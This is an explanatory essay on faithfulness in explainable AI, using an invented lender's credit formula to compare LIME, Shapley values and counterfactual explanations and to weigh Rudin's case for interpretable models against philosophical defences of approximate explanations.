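# Explanation-Explanandum Matching: Faithfulness as a Criterion for AI Explanations in Law and Machine Learning

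## What is being explained, and what an explanation claims about it

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models, programs that learn from past cases to predict new ones, when deciding who gets a loan or which patient to treat first. Many of these models combine so many quantities that nobody can follow how they arrive at a particular output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to explain these outputs. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the explanation offered for it the explanans. If the two don't correspond, the explanation is not evidence about the decision, however sensible it sounds. Computer scientists call this correspondence faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately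 represents a model's behaviour for a particular input.

US credit law also requires a form of faithfulness. A creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation must match what it explains. Some demand an exact match, which in practice means replacing complex models with ones that people can read. Others accept a good approximation. Others think that a person who receives an unfavorable decision needs a legal justification of it more than an account of the model. This disagreement is hard to understand or settle without first asking what the explanation is supposed to match.

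### Explanandum and explanans

The philosopher Carl Hempel required that explanans and explanandum both be true. The usual reason, given by Páez (2019) in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is that without this condition the phlogiston theory, which accounted for burning by a substance that does not exist, would count as a genuine explanation. In Hempel's best-known scheme, the explanans consists of general laws and statements of particular conditions, and the explanandum follows from them by deduction.

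It is widely accepted that the explanans must be true, but the explanandum is easier to get wrong. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) requires the explanandum to be a fact, and finds suitable facts among the mathematical parts of a model, such as its parameters and the equations that connect them. A letter explaining why a loan applicant "is a bad risk" starts from a much less certain claim. The model did predict that she would default, but nobody knows whether she would have, since she never got the loan.

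Philosophers disagree on whether explanations of large models can meet the truth condition. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity makes no difference, because a neural network's output can be deduced from its input and a full list of its weights, however long that list is. Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that nobody can verify those weights or relate them to the original input features, and that a description of one model's parameters lacks the generality of a law. The objection about verification seems too strong, because a model's owner can read its weights from a file. The objection about features is harder to answer, because a list of a hundred million numbers, even if true, explains a refusal only in a sense that helps no one.

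A refused loan has at least five possible explananda. The first is the single output, the score the model gave the applicant. The second is the computation, the steps inside the model that turned her data into the score. Two models can match on every score but compute them differently. The third is the model's general behaviour across all applicants. Páez classifies common explanation methods by whether they explain one prediction (local methods) or the whole function (global methods). Global methods usually use a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one.

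An explanation can also be about the institution's decision. The lender chose the model, the cut-off and the data, and a loan officer may have been free to overrule the result, so an account of the score alone can miss why the applicant was refused. Shanklin and colleagues state that they set human intervention aside and study only refusals determined entirely by the model and its threshold.

The last candidate is the world that the model predicts, for example why people with certain records fail to repay. A central point of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is that XAI by default explains the model, not the world, although users often believe the opposite. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) retells a medical case in which the two explanations differ greatly. Researchers trained a neural network to sort pneumonia patients by risk, and it gave patients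 with a history of asthma a low probability of death. "The patient has asthma" was a true explanation of the low score but a badly wrong explanation of anything in the patient's lungs. Doctors knew that asthmatics were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also fail to match its explanandum while convincing its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Their example is a second program, trained on human-written reasons, that generates reasons for a model's decision. Its text will read well but may have nothing to do with the model. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness carries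 legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and conclude that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

The reverse combination, a faithful but implausible explanation, can be very useful. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. Their explanation of one prediction put the weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If their method had favoured explanations that people find sensible, it would have hidden this flaw.

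Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that much of the field fits its methods to human intuition, with heatmaps that look right. They also distinguish explanations, the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it whether or not they played any part.

The risk of a mismatch depends on where the explanation comes from. An interpretable model is one whose own computation people can follow, such as a short rule list. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and some researchers hold that no other kind of explanation is acceptable when the stakes are high. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure run after the model has given its output, so they may not match what the model computed.

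### An invented lender

An invented lender, adapted from a numerical example by Shanklin and colleagues, uses a model that computes the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an applicant defaults to the probability that she repays. This score starts at −6. It rises by 4 if she has both a short credit history and high utilization (the share of her credit limits already in use), but either one alone adds nothing. A delinquency (a late payment on her record) adds 3, and many recent inquiries by other lenders add 2.5. The lender refuses credit when the score is above 0.

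The applicant has all four faults. Her score is −6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 3.5, which corresponds to a default probability of about 97%, and the lender turns her down.

This formula is interpretable, and anyone who can read it does not need a post-hoc method. But LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations require only inputs and outputs, and this model is small enough for a reader to check their results.

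LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts. It breaks a case into components that are either present or absent, here the four faults. It makes altered copies of the case by switching some components off at random, runs each copy through the model and records the output. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. Finally it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, to the recorded outputs. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

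$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the original model *f* near the case *x*, with $\pi_x$ as the weighting by nearness, and the second penalizes complexity.

The result is a modest claim that, close to this case, the model behaves roughly like this weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter near one case may not matter in general, and that if a model is highly non-linear even near that case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

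The result depends heavily on what counts as "close". Fitting a weighted sum to the scores of all sixteen combinations of the lender's four faults, with every combination counted equally, gives delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, and short history and high utilization 2 each. If each fault that is switched off instead divides a combination's weight by nine, history and utilization rise to 3.6 each and overtake delinquency. (If each removal divides the weight by *r*, their coefficient is 4*r*/(1 + *r*), so they overtake delinquency once *r* exceeds 3.) This happens because high utilization is nearly always present among combinations that resemble the applicant's, so removing the short history nearly always takes away the full 4 points. Both fits are calculated correctly and describe the same model over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

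A fitted sum also does not have to match the score it explains. With equal weights, the sum above gives the applicant 2.5, but the model gave her 3.5. Lundberg and Lee require the two to match exactly on the explained case, and they call this requirement local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get no credit, and that a feature's credit never fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Only one way of assigning credit satisfies all three requirements. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in the 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee call their version for models SHAP.

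To compute Shapley values for the refused applicant, start from a reference point, say a faultless applicant with a score of −6. Switch her inputs to the refused applicant's one at a time, in some order, and note how far the score moves at each switch. Repeat for every possible order and average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_{i,\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{i,\pi}) \right]$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all orders π, $S_{i,\pi}$ is the set of inputs switched before input *i*, and *v* is the change in score from switching a set of inputs.

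Four inputs can be entered in 24 orders. Delinquency adds 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5. Short history adds 4 in the 12 orders where high utilization has already been entered and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 2. High utilization also averages 2, because it adds 4 only when short history has already been entered. The values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 sum to 9.5, the distance from −6 to 3.5, so they divide that distance into shares. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, whose procedure Shanklin and colleagues examine, proposed that adverse action notices give the factors with the largest such shares. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries.

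Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The procedure finds the input closest to the person's own for which the model gives the outcome she would have preferred, and reports the difference between the two inputs. The claim is that if her input had differed in this way and otherwise stayed the same, the model's output would have been different. This describes how the model responds to an edited file. It does not predict what will happen to a woman who spends five years building a longer credit history, because everything else in her file changes during that time as well.

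For the refused applicant the search has a quick end.

| Fault | Shapley value | Score with this fault alone removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | −0.5 | approval |
| High utilization | 2 | −0.5 | approval |
| Delinquency | 3 | 0.5 | refusal |
| Many inquiries | 2.5 | 1.0 | refusal |

Either a longer history or lower utilization would have been enough on its own to get her the loan, but removing the delinquency, which has the largest Shapley value, would not. The counterfactual ranks the faults in almost the reverse order of the Shapley values. The formula supports both rankings, which differ because they rest on different contrasts. The Shapley values account for the whole 9.5-point difference between this applicant and one with no faults. The counterfactual accounts for her being refused rather than approved. To be approved, she needs a change worth at least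 3.5 points, and a single change is worth that much only if it removes the joint penalty.

Mistaking one claim for the other can mislead a reader. An applicant whose notice names delinquency and inquiries may reasonably suppose that clearing up the delinquency would help her most. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilization figure in her file were wrong, such a notice would give her no reason to check it.

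Ranking faults by single changes can also mislead. In a reversed example from Shanklin and colleagues, she loses the 4 points if either fault is present. Fixing only one fault then changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight, even though she loses 4 points because of them. Shapley values would still assign 2 points to each.

The Shapley ranking has a weakness too, because it depends on the reference applicant. Another applicant, with high utilization and no other fault, also scores −6 and gets her loan. Measured against her, the refused applicant's short history accounts for the full 4 points and moves to the top of the list, while utilization drops to zero. Both reference applicants are possible, and nothing in the model determines which one to use.

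Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation of this type does not by itself determine what is being claimed. A row of numbers beside a list of inputs could be a forecast of how the score will move when each input changes, a ranking of the inputs, or just a way of picking out the top few. Only claims can be true, so Hempel's condition does not apply to "delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5" until somebody says which claim the numbers express.

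### Faithful to the model or to the data

All these explanations at least concern the lender's model. Watson describes a deeper uncertainty, which he calls "ambiguous fidelity". By his account, everyone agrees that explanations must be faithful, but few say what they must be faithful to. He imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. When Jack asks why, he may want to know what about the algorithm led to this output, or what is going on in his body. The first question is comparatively easy to answer, since anyone with access to the model can change the inputs and watch the output. Answering the second involves all the difficulties of medical research.

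The same ambiguity turns up inside the mathematics of Shapley values. To leave an input out, a method has to put something in its place. The lender's reference applicant was one fixed person; SHAP averages over many people, and there are two ways to choose them. Interventional values draw the missing inputs from the whole population, whatever the inputs already in place. Conditional values draw them only from people who share those inputs. In symbols, with $x_S$ for the inputs in place and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones:

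$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \quad \text{(interventional)}, \qquad v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \quad \text{(conditional)}$$

If the inputs are independent of one another, the two coincide. In real data they seldom are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a model that takes two inputs and returns the first. Each input is 0 or 1 with probability ½, and the two are always equal in the data. For a person whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is a difference of ½ to divide between the inputs.

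Interventional values assign the full ½ to input 1. Fixing input 2 at 1 while drawing input 1 from the whole population leaves the average output at ½, so input 2 gets 0. With conditional values, input 1 must also be 1 when input 2 is 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input comes first in the order therefore gets the full ½, and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets ¼, even though the model does not use input 2.

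Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain error in the conditional version. They think attributions should reflect what the inputs cause the algorithm to output, and input 2 causes nothing. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones only as an approximation that was easier to compute, so Janzing and colleagues are defending the approximation over the definition. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored the conditional version for uses in risk management. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports their objection that computing interventional values means evaluating the model at points where no data ever lie. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds merit in both versions, because interventional values describe the form of the function, while conditional ones spread credit among correlated inputs in a way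 that can reveal hidden dependencies.

Whether spreading credit in this way is a fault or useful depends on what the inputs are. Suppose input 1 is a postcode and input 2 is a protected trait such as ethnicity, in a town so segregated that one always matches the other. The lender's model uses only the postcode. Interventional values give ethnicity zero credit, which is correct because deleting the ethnicity column would not change any score. Conditional values give ethnicity half the credit, which is also correct in the sense that anyone who knows an applicant's ethnicity knows her score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects the conditional approach with the search for proxies, inputs that stand in for something the model should not use, as in redlining, where lenders refused whole neighbourhoods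 and thereby the minorities who lived there.

Suppose a second lender's model uses ethnicity and ignores the postcode. In this town it gives the same scores as the first model and the same conditional values, a quarter each. An auditor who had only the scores and conditional values could not tell the two models apart, but interventional values would distinguish them. This supports Watson's advice that someone who suspects a model of relying on a sensitive attribute should look at the model and use marginal measures, his name for the interventional kind. The advice fits a suspicion that a model uses ethnicity directly. If the suspicion is that the postcode serves as a proxy for ethnicity, the first model's interventional value of zero for ethnicity is correct but does not settle whether it does.

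The same small-town example shows defects in each kind of value. Conditional values depend on which columns the auditor chooses to list. The postcode gets the whole ½ if it is the only column listed, but its share falls to ¼ if ethnicity is listed too, even though the model and the applicants are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues observe that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore differ only because the auditors listed different columns.

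Computing interventional values requires scoring people who do not exist, such as someone with a postcode from one side of town and the ethnicity typical of the other. A model that only returns input 1 can score them without difficulty, but a complex model's training data contained no such people, so its scores for them are extrapolations. Watson cites an example from Hooker and Mentch, in which testing the importance of pregnancy in a medical model requires predictions for pregnant men. Freiesleben and König think that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves in regions covered by its training data, and they find the reliance on extrapolation highly problematic.

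A proposal by Frye and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, gives a third answer because it counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If ethnicity determines where people in the town can live, ethnicity always comes first. It then receives the entire ½, and the postcode, the only input the model uses, receives zero.

Watson argues that the dispute between interventional and conditional values needs no resolution, because the two camps ask different questions and should expect different answers. Which question is right depends on the context and purpose of the inquiry. That seems correct, but when the conditional rule gives ethnicity half the credit, this reflects an association among the lender's applicants and does not yet explain why people default. Watson asks for a causal model of the underlying system before anyone uses conditional measures to learn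 about the world, and a lender with only a table of past loans does not have one.

Freiesleben and König advise naming the explanandum before choosing a method. It might be the model's prediction, the real quantity the model is meant to predict, or some element inside the model, depending on the explanation's purpose. The next step is to name the explanans, such as the model's inputs or part of its training data, and then the link between the two, which may be causal or merely an association. They suspect that many disputes over how to sample the missing inputs are unrecognized disputes over the explanandum. The invented lender could follow this advice by adding a few words. It could tell the applicant, "Delinquency and recent inquiries account for most of the difference between you and an applicant with no faults." That statement is true, and she can see that it does not tell her what to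 change.

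## The case for an exact match

Anyone can check what the lender tells its applicant against the lender's four-input formula. If the lender replaces the formula with a black box, a model too complicated for anybody to follow, LIME or a similar method will still produce the same kind of sentence, but nobody can check it by reading the model. Some researchers conclude that such a sentence does not explain the model at all. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), is the best-known statement of this view. She wants organizations to use models that people can read for decisions such as those about bail and credit.

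### Why a simpler stand-in must go wrong

By "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate model. Her argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model, simple enough for people to read.
2. If this second model were completely faithful to the black box, the two would be equal, and nobody would need the black box any more.
3. A black box that equals a readable model was interpretable all along.
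4. So a separate, simpler explanation of a genuine black box misrepresents it for some inputs.
5. A person who receives the explanation cannot tell whether her own case is one of them.
6. She therefore cannot trust the explanation, and it gives her no grounds for trusting the black box.

Her example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Say the lender refuses 10,000 applicants, and its surrogate model would refuse 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 are given reasons for refusal from a model that would have approved them. The lender can find these people by running both models on every file, but each applicant has only a letter and cannot tell from it whether the reasons are wrong.

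A surrogate can also agree with the black box 90% of the time and still get every refusal wrong. This would happen if the 10,000 refusals came from 100,000 applications and the surrogate approved everyone.

The argument is weaker against methods that explain one case at a time. Shapley values may describe other applicants badly, but they always match the model's output in the applicant's own case, which is the only one she asked about.

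Rudin herself describes exact reasons that are much shorter than the model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one. The invented lender's formula also allows a short, exact reason. The lender refuses applicants who score more than 6 points. Delinquency and inquiries together add only 5.5, and the joint penalty adds 4, so the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have a short history, high utilization and at least one of the other two faults. "You have a short history, high utilization and a delinquency" is therefore a complete and exact reason, although it leaves out most of the formula.

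This qualifies premise 2, since an exact explanation of one decision does not have to equal the whole model. But it helps little with black boxes. The lender can read its formula, so it knows that these three faults always lead to a refusal. If the model were a black box with fifty yes-or-no inputs, the lender would have to test about 140 trillion combinations of the other 47 inputs to establish the same thing by trial and error.

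### Same outputs or same computation

The 90% figure concerns outputs. Rudin considers it a more important problem that an explanation can give almost the same outputs as the model and still be wrong about how the model arrives at them. Two rules for refusing credit show this.

- Rule A: refuse if the applicant uses more than 80% of her credit limits.
- Rule B: refuse if other lenders have made more than five recent inquiries about her.

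Suppose that in the lender's records everyone above 80% also has more than five inquiries, and nobody else does. The two rules agree on every applicant so far. If the lender decides by rule A and explains by rule B, the explanation has a fidelity of 100%, but all 10,000 letters give a false reason. If an applicant waits for the inquiries to drop off her record but keeps her cards near their limits, the lender will refuse her again.

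More records of the same kind would not expose the mistake, but a single made-up file with high utilization and no inquiries would, because the two rules give different decisions for it. Even this test would miss some differences in computation. The lender's formula and the short rule derived from it above give the same decision for all sixteen combinations of faults, but only the formula computes a score. The short rule seems to be enough for an applicant who wants to know why she got no loan, while an engineer looking for an error in the score needs the formula. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation that tracks the system's behaviour without matching its computation is often enough for people to judge whether a decision was justified.

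Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". She seems right that ProPublica's model did not establish how COMPAS works, though a summary of predictions can still show whether Black defendants tend to get higher scores.

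### Insincere reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, raise the mismatch as a legal objection. People who ask for the reasons for a decision want the ones that produced it, but post-hoc methods give them a rationale fitted to the decision afterwards. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they do not mean that an algorithm has intentions.

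The main example is an invented law school that admits students based only on their score on the LSAT entrance test and their undergraduate grade average. The school uses a neural network whose boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and it explains the network's decisions with a straight line that fits the curve well near the middle. A rejected applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

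LIME would avoid this error by fitting a new line near each applicant. Babic and Cohen think this only makes the insincerity plainer. Two rejected students who compare their letters may find that the formula behind one rejection would have admitted the other. Something similar can happen at the invented lender, even with Shapley values. Its notice lists delinquency and inquiries as the refused applicant's main faults. Her neighbour has only those two faults, scores −6 + 3 + 2.5 = −0.5, and gets a loan. The notice correctly reports the two largest shares of the applicant's score, but she could fairly complain that they were not why the lender refused her.

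Babic and Cohen also compare post-hoc methods to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why a judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk could have given that as the reason instead. The analogy fits a surrogate trained only on past decisions, like rule B. It fits LIME and Shapley values less well, because they change the inputs and run the model again. A clerk who could send the same prisoner back to the same judge in a different shirt would soon learn that the shirt made no difference.

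Appeal courts accept a judge's stated reasons without asking whether they were the real ones, so one could object that AI explanations should not face a stricter test. Babic and Cohen answer that courts have little choice, because people often do not know their own motives. They see no excuse for the same tolerance when an interpretable model would let anyone see what led to the result. They also show how this tolerance can hide discrimination. They imagine a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences, always citing a lack of remorse, and never uses that ground against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares them.

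They would presume in favour of an interpretable model until someone shows that an opaque one suits the task better, rather than ban black boxes in general. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept some loss of accuracy to keep the model interpretable. Rudin proposes a stricter rule, under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Her milder alternative would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

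### Verification in place of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* goes further and proposes to stop giving a system's users post-hoc explanations. It restates Rudin's dilemma as a paradox. A surrogate that matches the black box completely is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, the relation between the two models remains opaque, so explaining it takes a third model, then a fourth, and so on. The first half repeats premise 2. The second half is doubtful, because the lender can measure how far the surrogate's outputs depart from the black box's by running both on the same files, without a third model.

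Under this proposal, qualified experts would test a system's outputs, certify its performance and keep audit records. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* compares this approach to the use of acetaminophen, a painkiller that patients have taken safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Developers would still use tools such as SHAP to find faults in their models, but would no longer present the results as explanations of decisions. In support, the paper cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and its explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

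An applicant could learn from certification that the lender's model predicts default well overall, but not that her own file contains a wrong utilization figure. Credit decisions are also harder to verify than painkillers, because experts have no outcomes to check the refusals against.

*Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, supports explanation but argues for a better kind. It calls post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and asks policy makers to draw up "no-go" zones for them. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends interpretable models, perhaps with compulsory audits. It also concedes that ordinary interpretable models become unreadable at realistic sizes, since nobody can take in a weighted sum of 100 terms.

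Witzel and colleagues propose a technique from PolyML, a company that two of them founded or lead and where the third is chief data scientist. The technique selects a few inputs, typically three to seven, before anyone builds a model, and they maintain that any model built on these inputs is interpretable. The invented lender's model is a counterexample. It has only four inputs, but a list of them would not reveal that short history and high utilization count only when they occur together. Witzel and colleagues also recommend graphs of how inputs interact, but they say the technique explains the data, not any particular model, and the refused applicant asked about the model.

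### What interpretable models cost

If interpretable models predicted much worse than black boxes, a lender that used one to give exact reasons would make more bad loans and refuse more people who would have repaid. Recent evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small for tabular data, such as credit records.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 people. Their interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine. It learns a curve for each input and a term for some pairs of inputs, then adds up the results, so a reader can look up exactly what each term contributed. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person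 who has had a heart attack above one who has not.

| Model | Kind | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | large pretrained model for tables | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | boosted decision trees | 0.8439 |
| Explainable boosting machine | interpretable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | boosted decision trees | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | weighted sum | 0.8405 |

In 10,000 such pairs of people, TabICL would put about ten more in the right order than the interpretable model. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. These scores exclude two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis (a chest scan and an earlier finding of heart disease). Leaving them out lowered every model's score by about 0.05, over ten times the spread among all ten models. The interpretable model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

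The study used health data, and lending data may behave differently. Its interpretable model also had 37 inputs, so following it means reading 37 curves and the terms for pairs of inputs. Together these describe the computation exactly, but they would hardly fit in a letter.

The closest evidence on credit is older and comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin, whose own team won a prize there with an interpretable model, reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models. She also reports that, on data from one Florida county, a list of three rules predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for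 anyone with more than three.

Other comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a new interpretable neural network that outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all its datasets. On two of them it only matched the black boxes, so the standard models must have trailed the black boxes there, and on another it did slightly worse than two black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, though by a limited margin. It also reports a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

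Interpretability can mean longer training as well as lower accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and more expert labour, but thinks a flawed decision is worse than either.

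Babic and Cohen relay a mathematical argument for expecting interpretable models to be somewhat less accurate. These models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. It can be equally accurate, however, and Rudin offers a theory of why it often should be. A limited set of data usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large Rashomon set probably contains at least one interpretable model. The theory does not guarantee this, so a lender has to try building an interpretable model to find out whether an accurate one exists for its data.

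Even if the model is perfectly readable, a lender with something to hide could pick the comparison that ranks an applicant's faults in the order that suits the lender.

### Images and language

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. To identify a bird, such a network finds parts of the photograph that resemble parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These similarities determine the answer, and the networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But the match is exact only for this last step, because ordinary neural network layers still compute what counts as similar, and a reader cannot follow those layers.

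Language is an even harder case. Babic and Cohen list it with image recognition and genetic forecasting as areas where models may take millions of inputs, many of which mean nothing individually. Rudin's proposed rule applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. No short rule list can do what a large language model does, so the rule would not apply to language models. Witzel and colleagues exclude generative AI entirely.

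*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* covers language models, including agents, which are systems where a language model decides which software tools to use and in what order. Because an agent may take different steps each time, the paper recommends tamper-resistant records of what it did. Such a record can show exactly which steps the agent took, but it does not explain why the model chose them.

A lender could still keep part of the exact match by using a language model only to count the late payments in an applicant's bank statements and leaving the decision to its formula. The formula would supply exact reasons, and the applicant could check the count herself. If the language model made the decision, the lender could offer her only an approximation of the reasons or a certificate that the system usually works.

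## The case for approximate explanations

A lender that makes decisions with a black-box model can only approximately explain them, and Rudin considers such explanations untrustworthy. Several philosophers reply that scientists routinely explain complicated things with approximate models, some of them deliberately false. In their short survey of this debate, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh place Will Fleisher and Páez among the optimists.

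### Explanations as idealized models

Fleisher, writing in 2022, set out to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, which he finds in the work of Rudin and of Babic. On his reading, the objection is that a model which computes something different from the black box, and sometimes gives different outputs, probably gives no significant understanding of it. He accepts that post-hoc explanations have both defects but denies that the conclusion follows. His counterexample is the ideal gas law,

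$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas through a constant *R*. The model behind the law treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting one another. No such gas exists, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, is more accurate. But the law's predictions are close enough in many conditions, physicists know which conditions those are, and a student who learns it understands gases better than she did before. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this sort an idealization.

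According to Fleisher, LIME resembles an idealized scientific model. Its weighted sum is simple enough to compute with pen and paper. It sets the weights of minor features to zero, which marks them as making no real difference, much as the ideal gas law does by leaving out the attraction between molecules. When LIME explains why a classifier labelled a photograph as a cat, it greys out everything except the parts that mattered, such as the face. It also ignores large changes to the input, because people can more easily act on small ones. Biologists simplify for a similar reason when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, so that nothing obscures the long-run benefit of returning favours.

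Accuracy is also only one virtue of an explanation. According to *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, an explanation is a generalization that shows what would happen in other cases. It is deeper if it is more accurate, covers more cases, or uses more abstract variables.

The invented lender shows how a false model can work well. Suppose its formula now sits inside a black box, and LIME explains the refusal with a weighted sum. One such sum, the narrow fit, gives most weight to combinations that resemble the applicant's:

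−9.24 + 3.6 (short history) + 3.6 (high utilization) + 3 (delinquency) + 2.5 (inquiries)

This explanation misdescribes the model's computation. It adds 3.6 points for a short history even when utilization is low, and it gives an applicant with no faults a score of −9.24 when the model gives her −6. But it gives the same decision as the model for all sixteen combinations of faults.

Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that successful explanations may be rare at present. He argues only that approximation does not rule out understanding in principle. His reply does not answer Rudin's complaint that an applicant cannot tell whether her own explanation is one of the wrong ones.

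### What a user can do with an explanation

Páez reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Since he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a black box in the traditional philosophical sense, he proposes aiming for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed understands the collapse, even though the theory is strictly false. A subway map distorts distances and tunnels, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and whether a representation meets that standard depends on its use. He asks that a surrogate model fit the black box well, come with enough information about its limitations, and be understandable to the people it is for.

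In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez later ties understanding to successful use. A person understands a model if she can work with it and correctly predict what it would do with different input. Researchers can therefore test understanding by asking people to make such predictions.

The refused applicant might ask what would happen if she fixed one fault. The table compares the model's outputs with those of the narrow fit and the wide fit. The wide fit is the sum that LIME produces when all sixteen combinations count equally.

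| Fault removed | Model | Wide fit | Narrow fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | −0.5, approval | 0.5, refusal | −0.14, approval |
| High utilization | −0.5, approval | 0.5, refusal | −0.14, approval |
| Delinquency | 0.5, refusal | −0.5, approval | 0.46, refusal |
| Many inquiries | 1.0, refusal | 0, approval | 0.96, refusal |

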